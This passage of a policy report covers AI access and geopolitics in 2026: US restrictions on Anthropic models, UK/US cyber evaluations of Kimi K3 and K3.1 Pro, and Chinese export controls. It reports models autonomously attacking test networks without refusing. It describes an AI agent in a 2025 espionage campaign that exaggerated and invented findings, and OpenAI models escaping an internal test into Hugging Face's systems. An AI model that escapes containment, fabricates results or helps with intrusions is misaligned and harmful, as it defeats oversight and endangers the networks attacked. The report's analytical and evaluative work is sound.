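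Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They also compare AI with strong encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s and restricted for export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, until Washington largely gave up. Closed models are more like GPS because the owner runs the service and can stop it, while open-weight models are more like encryption. Galileo's history suggests that friendly governments will pay heavily for an alternative even if nobody cuts them off again, though a satellite system lasts for many years and a frontier model is out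 of date within months.

### Review and guarantees since June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Compliance Week, it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, but was shortened after industry leaders objected that it would slow them down against China. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so the R Street Institute sees the June letter as imposing the same regime the order ruled out, with less process.

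After the shutdown, Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures, so that companies and officials could agree on which ones call for action. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does most of the technical work on the government's side. Rasser reports that it has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers, but employs only about 30 people and has received about $30 million since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

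All of these arrangements are between the American government and American companies, and none gives foreign customers notice of a shutdown, a hearing or a way to appeal. Maldonado points out that the two sides settled in June through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without legislation, officials will keep resorting to "ad hoc legal contortions".

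Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to review frontier models before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to test a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. Remedies would range from a patch for a narrow problem to restricted access for a grave one. Allies would recognise the agency's reviews and in time share its test standards, starting with the ten governments in an existing network of AI testing bodies.

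Maldonado proposes written notice, time to make repairs and a right of appeal. Before restricting an American closed model, the government would also have to show that the same capability was not already available from open-weight or foreign systems. This condition might well have prevented the June order, because Commerce could not have met it if Anthropic's tests were sound.

Either plan would make a sudden shutdown less likely, but neither would oblige the United States to keep serving anyone abroad. Macron's proposal for trusted partners and the negotiated access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would come closer to that. Since June, foreign institutions have had places on a list that Anthropic draws up in consultation with the US government, and a place may not cover the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic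 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA's access to Mythos 5, which became public nine days later, did not include the new version.

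## Kimi K3 and the risk of misuse

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A country that builds no frontier models could keep using its own copy of K3 during another American shutdown. But a criminal gang could keep its copy too, because nobody can take back the weights once they have been downloaded.

A handful of companies is easier to police than hundreds, but this limits misuse only if they all keep control of their models, and Moonshot had just announced that it would not. How much this matters elsewhere depends on what K3 can do and how well closed models were already keeping attackers out.

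### The joint assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were due for release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave K3 two kinds of test.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks. In each, the model tries to turn a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24 percent, and the top American models averaged 76 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

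K3 never reached the final and most severe stage, which lets an attacker take over the target, so its 32 percent reflects only partial progress. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's failure to reach it on any task is strong evidence of a gap, but it doesn't prove that K3 can never finish such an attack. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in 20.

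In the second test, K3 attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network, and the full attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

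An attacker may care more about that one success than about the average, because a program can repeat the attempt. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the result is compatible with anything from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Real networks are also harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no defensive software. K3 faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once somebody had directed it to and given it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench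 alone.

K3 looks more worrying when safeguards are taken into account. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between 32 and 76 percent is therefore a gap in ability, and the gap in how much help a criminal could get from an ordinary account is probably smaller.

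### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

The same month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. It matches each open model with an earlier closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. In the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

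AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has a comparable tool. It avoided predicting that open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but by the autumn one open model had come close.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had limited the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice exercises but kept general programming. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent, so the filtering doubled the failure rate. The filtered model still did better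 than K3, which means the filtering slowed the advance in hacking ability but didn't stop it. That may be because a model that is good at programming in general is also better at finding faults in programs.

AISI tested the new Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, against Mythos 5, which Washington had barred foreigners from using in June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Martin (2026) gives the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither broke into the most difficult network, Zero Energy. K3.1 Pro refused none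 of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the results support a rough tie. Like the July results, they also come from networks without human defenders. But *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the small network still had other defenses: every machine had real-time antivirus software, and the designers had disabled the weaker ways of logging in.

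| Test | Best open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, July | K3: 32% | 76% (average of the top American models) |
| ExploitBench, most severe outcome | K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average of the top American models) |
| "The Last Ones", average step | K3: 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 (average of the top American models) |
| "The Last Ones", completed | K3: 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 (best two) |
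| Small hardened network, December | K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) |

Mythos 5 appeared in June and the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. This five-month gap is within the range AISI estimated in July, so the lag has held roughly steady while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

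Going by these dates, Anthropic's first Mythos 5 partners had almost five months with the model, apart from the interruption in June, before anyone could download something comparable. ENISA had about two months because it had to wait until September for access.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented misuse of a frontier model involved a closed one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its commercial coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state.

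According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It surveyed the targets, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted what it stole. People stepped in at only a few decision points. The attackers used unsophisticated, largely open source tools, but the amount they could do at once was new. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

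This shows the limits of closed release. The group worked on behalf of a state whose own companies were publishing open-weight models, yet it used an American product through the ordinary commercial service, and Anthropic's safeguards did not keep it out. But because the model ran on Anthropic's service, the company could see the activity and investigate it. If the group had run downloaded weights on its own machines, no developer could have noticed.

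The benefit to people in other countries depends on how closely the company watches and what it chooses to tell them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most of the evidence comes from a single vendor describing misuse of its own product, and that nobody has independently verified how far the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic promised Washington in June 2026 that it would report significant misuse, but that promise does not cover a ministry in Brasília that is attacked through the same product.

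Developers of closed models can also cause harm. In July 2026, in the same week as the K3 assessment, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an internal test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the environment was isolated. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats the breakout as that week's most important AI news, ahead of the argument between the US and China over whose models others should use. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had chosen to reduce the safeguards and failed to contain the test. Restrictions on who may buy a closed model do not prevent this kind of accident.

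Hugging Face fended off the attack with the help of open-weight models, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. A company under attack can use such a model immediately, without sending evidence of the break-in to an outside developer, so open release also helps some defenders.

### Controls before and after release

Developers of closed and open-weight models have similar options before release but very different ones afterwards. The comparison below draws mainly on AISI's July analysis.

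| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hacking material out of training | Possible | Possible, as with K3.1 Pro |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Possible, with filters as a second barrier | Possible, but people who have the weights can often remove it |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer can watch all use of its service | No view of copies on private machines |
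| Banning accounts | Possible, though a banned user may open another | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Repairing weak safeguards | Developer can update them for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible, as in June 2026 | Impossible once people have copies |

Open-weight models are sometimes easier to control than the table suggests, because few people can run the largest ones at home. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Most users will therefore rent access from a hosting company. In a letter that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, an association of American start-ups argues that hosts could verify customers, keep logs and limit the rate of use.

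Hosting companies could do all of this, but an attacker will look for the host that does the least. Faisal reports that AISI used K3.1 Pro through an API, as released, and the model still refused nothing. Renting also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that organised crime is unlikely to be a main user of frontier AI because of the infrastructure and skills it requires. A gang that can rent the model doesn't need the infrastructure, and $42 per successful attack is affordable. The skills may still be an obstacle, and a gang would also need initial access to the network, which the testers supplied.

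Because so few developers are near the frontier, a single company's decision to publish a model largely determines when attackers elsewhere get a new capability. This concentration would reduce misuse if every leading developer kept its models closed or filtered them thoroughly. Currently, the cautious companies' controls only delay attackers' access to the capabilities of the best closed models by four to seven months. Countries without a developer have no part in these decisions.

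Less technical crimes probably depend even less on frontier models. Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, documented malicious use of language models was mostly for help with writing more convincing phishing messages, developing malware faster, translating and researching targets. A model that translates fluently lets a gang write to victims in a language none of its members speak. Ordinary open models have been able to do this for some time, so their lag behind the frontier gives defenders no extra time to prepare. AISI's results can't be applied to these crimes, because it tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

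### Denied the best model, exposed to the next best

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June shutdown and the spread of open models together put defenders at a disadvantage. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending networks, but a foreign government can cut off access to them within days. Attackers don't face the same risk. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and attackers can abuse closed models through ordinary accounts, where nationality is hard to check. A country can therefore lose access to the best model for defending its networks while its attackers keep one nearly as good.

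The evidence that these models help defenders is fairly good. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, has said the British government uses frontier models to find weaknesses that would once have taken weeks or months to find. A government that loses access to these models would have to return to the slower method.

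But a cut-off country is in a better position than this argument implies, because its defenders can download any open-weight model that its attackers can. If an ordinary criminal were using K3.1 Pro, a Kenyan bank could use the same model to search its own systems first, provided it could afford to buy or rent the machines. The bank would still lose the preparation time and any chance of matching an attacker with a better closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski partly agree. They call an older model "a floor, not parity", but say that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first, doesn't require a frontier model.

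Losing preparation time can still be serious because repairs are slow, as Anthropic found during Project Glasswing. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to test and install every fix on machines that may be running a hospital or a power grid. A country that starts five months late may still have many known but unfixed weaknesses when everyone else becomes able to find them.

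### Basic failings

A stronger objection to the argument is that attackers seldom need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. In the AI-assisted campaigns before they wrote, attackers got in through unpatched software, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its government, before any of these models existed. The two academics conclude that, for a country with little money, a pound spent on better basic security almost certainly buys more protection than a pound spent on training a model.

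Official advice has been similar. In April 2026 the British government told companies to take the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from the NCSC in New Zealand, which also has no frontier developer, says that ordinary security controls remain the best protection and gives senior managers questions to ask their security teams. Britain's NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review.

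For countries with weak basic security, this objection undermines only half of the double-exposure argument. A ministry that hasn't updated its servers for three years would lose little by being denied Mythos 5, because it already cannot fix the flaws it knows about, and the model might find a thousand more. But in July, K3 could attack that kind of target alone, given a way in. A well-defended French power company has more to lose from late access to Mythos 5 and less to fear from K3. The spread of capable models therefore hurts poor countries more than American restrictions on the best ones do.

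The objection has also lost some force over 2026. In March, the NCSC reported that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a business network to completing more than half of it in 18 months. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model finished. By late July, several closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and K3 had done so once. Around the beginning of December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the test network Zero Energy, while K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to. Zero Energy contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and one model got in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

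The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). fromIT reports that the agency now considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The agency still advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes promptly, but "promptly" now means within hours. A large bank may be able to do that, but a district hospital with one technician cannot, whichever models it has access to.

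None of these networks had people watching for intruders. The NCSC found in March that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so an organisation with somebody monitoring its systems may do much better than the tests suggest. Even so, the NCSC expects AI-driven malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames decades of getting away with "tech on the cheap". Britain spends far more on cybersecurity than most countries in the Global South, so the warning probably applies even more to them.

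### Who can test the models

A country can evaluate frontier models without producing them, as Britain does. It has no frontier developer of its own, since London's DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, but AISI's tests are the main public evidence on K3 and K3.1 Pro. Few others can do this work. CAISI has a much smaller budget, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, and belonging to the ten-government network of AI testing bodies does not mean a government can run such tests.

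Running the models is relatively cheap. AISI put the cost of a full attempt on "The Last Ones" at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so ten attempts with either cost less than $1,000. The larger expense is paying experts to build realistic networks and interpret what happens in them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national programme of testing and training specialists would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. That is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, but it may be more than some countries spend on their entire cybersecurity agency.

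Any government with enough computing power can download an openly released model, test it without asking permission, and repeat the test later on exactly the same version. To measure the full abilities of a closed model, a government needs the developer to switch off the safeguards, and a developer is more likely to do that for Britain than for Zambia.

Anyone can read what AISI publishes, so other countries don't have to repeat every test. But British and American testers choose what to examine, and so far that has mostly been a browser component and networks modelled on companies. A tax office in Dakar that depends on a 15-year-old database would learn little about its own risk from those tests. It also wouldn't learn whether a model's safeguards work as well in Wolof as in English.

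Testing a model also doesn't give a country any say over its release. The K3 assessment came out before the weights did, but neither the British nor the American government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing them. As Webster points out, the Chinese government certainly could have, and that it didn't suggests Chinese officials considered the risk acceptable. At the time, K3 was well behind the American models at hacking.

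## Whether Chinese open models will stay available

Many organisations outside the United States and China count on Chinese open-weight models in case of another shutdown like the one in June 2026. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley, and that they would suffer more than China's own industry if the supply stopped. The American and Chinese governments have since taken steps that could reduce that supply.

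### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

On 8 July, eight days after Washington lifted its controls on Fable 5, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The report, published by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the meetings. China's commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Two of the sources said officials had considered limits on both closed and more open models, though the limits might apply only to future models. According to one source, officials also discussed treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence.

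Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. That worry is an obvious reason to want a Chinese Mythos. It is probably also a reason to keep Chinese models away from foreigners, because a Chinese model with the same skills would help anyone who downloaded it to attack Chinese networks.

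Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

None of this stopped Moonshot from launching Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled whether Chinese open models would stay available. Webster disagrees, because the same speech also called for security and controllability, and thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance these with openness.

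Webster gives several reasons why China has allowed open releases so far. These releases attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, put Chinese technology into other countries' software and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because much of the computing for users happens on other people's machines. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely, but considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would end it.

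### The proposal of 16 October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft item by item, reports that a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

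- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure is the same as in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, but that rule did not apply to open weights. Training takes very roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. Many large open models use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the size limit may cover models that the training limit does not. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size limit.

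The top-ten condition has no fixed level, so a small model could need a licence when it is released but not a year later, once ten others have overtaken it. The condition also covers the models a country would want as a substitute for the best American ones.

Other conditions depend on a model's training data or purpose. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The draft would also ban exports of agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) whose main purpose is defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Exporting AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws would require a licence, and exporting AI-driven generation of malicious code would be banned.

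### Why an API is exempt

A ministry spokesperson explained the distinction in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster. It depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. When a bank in Jakarta sends questions to a model in Hangzhou, the weights stay in Hangzhou, so the ministry does not count the service as an export of the model. The same goes for apps, websites and subscription software. But if the developer installs the model on the bank's own servers, the weights leave China and the developer needs a licence.

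This distinction is close to the one that critics of the American order in June wanted Washington to make, between handing over a technology and using it to answer questions. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's device, which is hard to reconcile with its own test because their weights do go abroad. Presumably it considers small models harmless.

The exemption lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. But an API does not suit a government looking for insurance, because it leaves the government as dependent on a Chinese company's servers as Fable's users were on Anthropic's. The draft requires a licence for the form of access that would make the government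 independent.

The requirement is light for now. Developers who publish a model openly would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as close to exporting as soon as they file. Some deployments on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad would get the same treatment, and members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China backs, would get further help. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so the draft would not affect K3. But as Token Runner notes, new open releases are not exempt. Moonshot's next model of that size would need the ministry's permission, even if the ministry currently intends to give it every time.

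### What the registrations show

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. One part of the draft took effect on the day it was published. Until the new catalogue is in force, a company must register with the ministry before it transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These requirements fit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient.

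On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan could not verify the post, and DeepSeek did not immediately comment. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

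Some reports wrongly treated this as an approval. Registration is not a licence, and people abroad had been using DeepSeek's models for almost two years, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. The registrations do show that a company could register in six days and that the ministry wanted the industry to know it, but not how the ministry would treat a model that worried it. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of that. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, when registration was already required, and it is the open model that later matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

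### Beijing's reasons

The ministry calls the revision routine, says it is aimed at no particular country and expects most AI technology to remain free to export. Its main reason is safety, because criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, adds a commercial reason. China used to import most of its advanced technology and now exports it as well, so it wants to prevent the loss of core technologies.

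The safety argument explains the ban on malicious code better than it explains the rest of the draft. A hacker can use a dangerous model about as well through an API as on a private server, unless the company monitors its customers, yet the draft doesn't restrict APIs. It also lists chip designs and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which looks like an attempt to protect an industry. China's other measures in 2026 also suggest that motive. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June it tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology.

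Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, without actually doing so. That seems right, and it matters even if the ministry never refuses a licence. A government that has built its services on Qwen or Kimi now has to consider how a quarrel with China might affect its access to the next version.

### Pressure from Washington

American policy could also interrupt the supply. By July, some American experts were calling for Washington to regulate the use of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge, and more exposed to politics, than people commonly assume. The American start-ups whose letter they discuss would put the controls on hosting companies.

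Washington has authority over American cloud companies and over Hugging Face, the American site where many people download open models. If it told those companies to drop Chinese models, a foreign hospital that rents Kimi from an American cloud would lose it as quickly as it lost Fable. The weights would still be available elsewhere, because Washington has no authority over a file on a server in Nairobi, but the hospital would need somewhere else to run them.

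The United States has already tightened its controls on chips. Earlier export controls had not stopped Chinese developers from renting American chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where Washington sees a high risk that chips will end up in Chinese hands. Those countries may therefore find it harder to buy the machines they would need to run an open model of their own.

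The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If each new model appears five months behind the best closed one, as K3.1 Pro did in hacking, someone who always installs the latest version is five to 11 months behind when releases come every six months. With a release every 12 months, the range is five to 17 months. Each model might also be weaker at release, because Moonshot would have less compute to train it. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gaps, but the rule applies to them too.

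How much compute Chinese companies will have is very uncertain. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would double the American lead over Chinese firms in 2027, from six times their compute to 12. By 2030 the lead could be 17 times if China struggles to make its own chips, or five if it succeeds. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American clouds, the lead could fall to three. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of these policies is most likely. A chip shortage might make Chinese companies more willing to publish weights, for the reason Webster gives, even as it slows their training of new models.

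### When both suppliers restrict at once

A country that plans to switch to a Chinese model when an American one disappears is probably less well protected than it thinks, because the same advance in AI could lead both governments to cut off access. The Commerce Department acted in June because of what Fable and Mythos could do to computer networks, and fear of the same skills helped bring Chinese officials and companies together within weeks. As an invented example, if each country had a 10 percent chance of cutting off its best models in a given year, and the two decisions were independent, both would do so in the same year only 1 percent of the time. If the same advance would alarm both governments into acting, the figure could be as high as 10 percent.

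It can fix part of this by downloading the weights beforehand. Many people have done so. 人民邮电报's *我国人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports from a government press conference that downloads of Chinese open models had passed ten billion worldwide. That is more than one per person alive, so many must be repeat or automated downloads, and nobody knows how many working copies exist.

| What a user relies on | Who could withdraw it | What the user would have left |
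|---|---|---|
| Weights on the user's own machines | Nobody | The whole model |
| A Chinese developer's API | The developer or Beijing | Nothing, without a copy of the weights |
| A Chinese model on an American cloud | The cloud company or Washington | The weights, if another host will run them |
| The next version | The developer or Beijing; Washington could delay it | The current version |
| Repairs and technical help | The developer or Beijing | Whatever other engineers can fix |

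A developer can release its next model under a stricter licence, but whether it can change the terms for an old one depends on the original licence's wording. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms.

### A hospital with a copy from 2026

A hypothetical hospital in Recife that downloaded Kimi K3 in August 2026 to summarise patient records and draft referral letters could easily store it on an ordinary hard drive. To run it, however, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Renting 64 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $1.1 million a year, which few hospitals could justify for paperwork. A smaller open model that needs four chips would cost about $70,000 a year. The hospital would do better to choose the smaller model, and to own the machines if it wants to be safe from foreign decisions.

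The hospital's copy of the model will summarise a record as well in 2030 as it did in 2026. Its medical information will be out of date, so it may recommend a drug that regulators have since withdrawn. The hospital can deal with much of that by supplying current guidelines with each request or by fine-tuning the model. It will also need someone who can keep old software running and repair any weakness that outsiders discover, because the developer may release fixes only in a new version. For this kind of work, the copy could plausibly last as long as the servers, perhaps five years. By then, the hospital would mainly be missing out on whatever better models were doing for other hospitals.

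The same copy of K3 would become outdated much faster if a ministry used it to look for security flaws in its tax system. K3 was among the strongest open models for this work in July, but by November anyone could download K3.1 Pro. An attacker with the newer model could then find flaws that the ministry's copy would miss, so K3 had kept its value for about four months. The ministry could also switch to K3.1 Pro, and to later models for as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. If Beijing ended open releases, criminals who rely on downloaded models would be stuck with the last one too, and the ministry's copy would stay useful against them for longer. It would be less useful against a foreign intelligence service with an unpublished model.

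## Whose languages and values the models learn

Even with its own copy of a Chinese model, the hospital in Recife still relies on the developer's choices about which Portuguese text to train the model on and which kinds of answers to reward in later training. The hospital can change only some of this by fine-tuning.

Critics who say that AI models don't represent most of the world may mean any of four things. A language may be scarce in the training data. A model may serve that language's speakers badly, with more mistakes or higher bills. The values and political views in its answers may be foreign to those speakers. Or the speakers may have had no say in its design. These problems often occur together, but one can exist without the others. Korean makes up less than 1 percent of the web pages in a common source of training text, yet the big developers all put special effort into it. A model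 could write flawless Arabic and still give moral advice that reflects Californian values.

### What the models read

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, lists each language's share of the pages in the March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers (millions) |
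|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98% | 135 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 560 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 215 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.37 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 13 |

Icelandic has nearly as many web pages as Tamil, with less than half a percent of the speakers. This is because people need to be online to write web pages, not because the big developers are American or Chinese. Icelanders are rich and almost all online. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that only 37 percent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide.

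These shares are rough. Common Crawl identifies languages with a program that knows 160 of the world's roughly 7,000, and it probably undercounts text in some non-Latin scripts. The crawl also covers only part of the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that English accounts for only 20 percent of web pages and Chinese for 19 percent, nearly four times the Chinese share of the crawl. If that estimate is roughly right, some of the apparent shortage of text in other languages comes from how the crawler collects pages, which a developer could correct.

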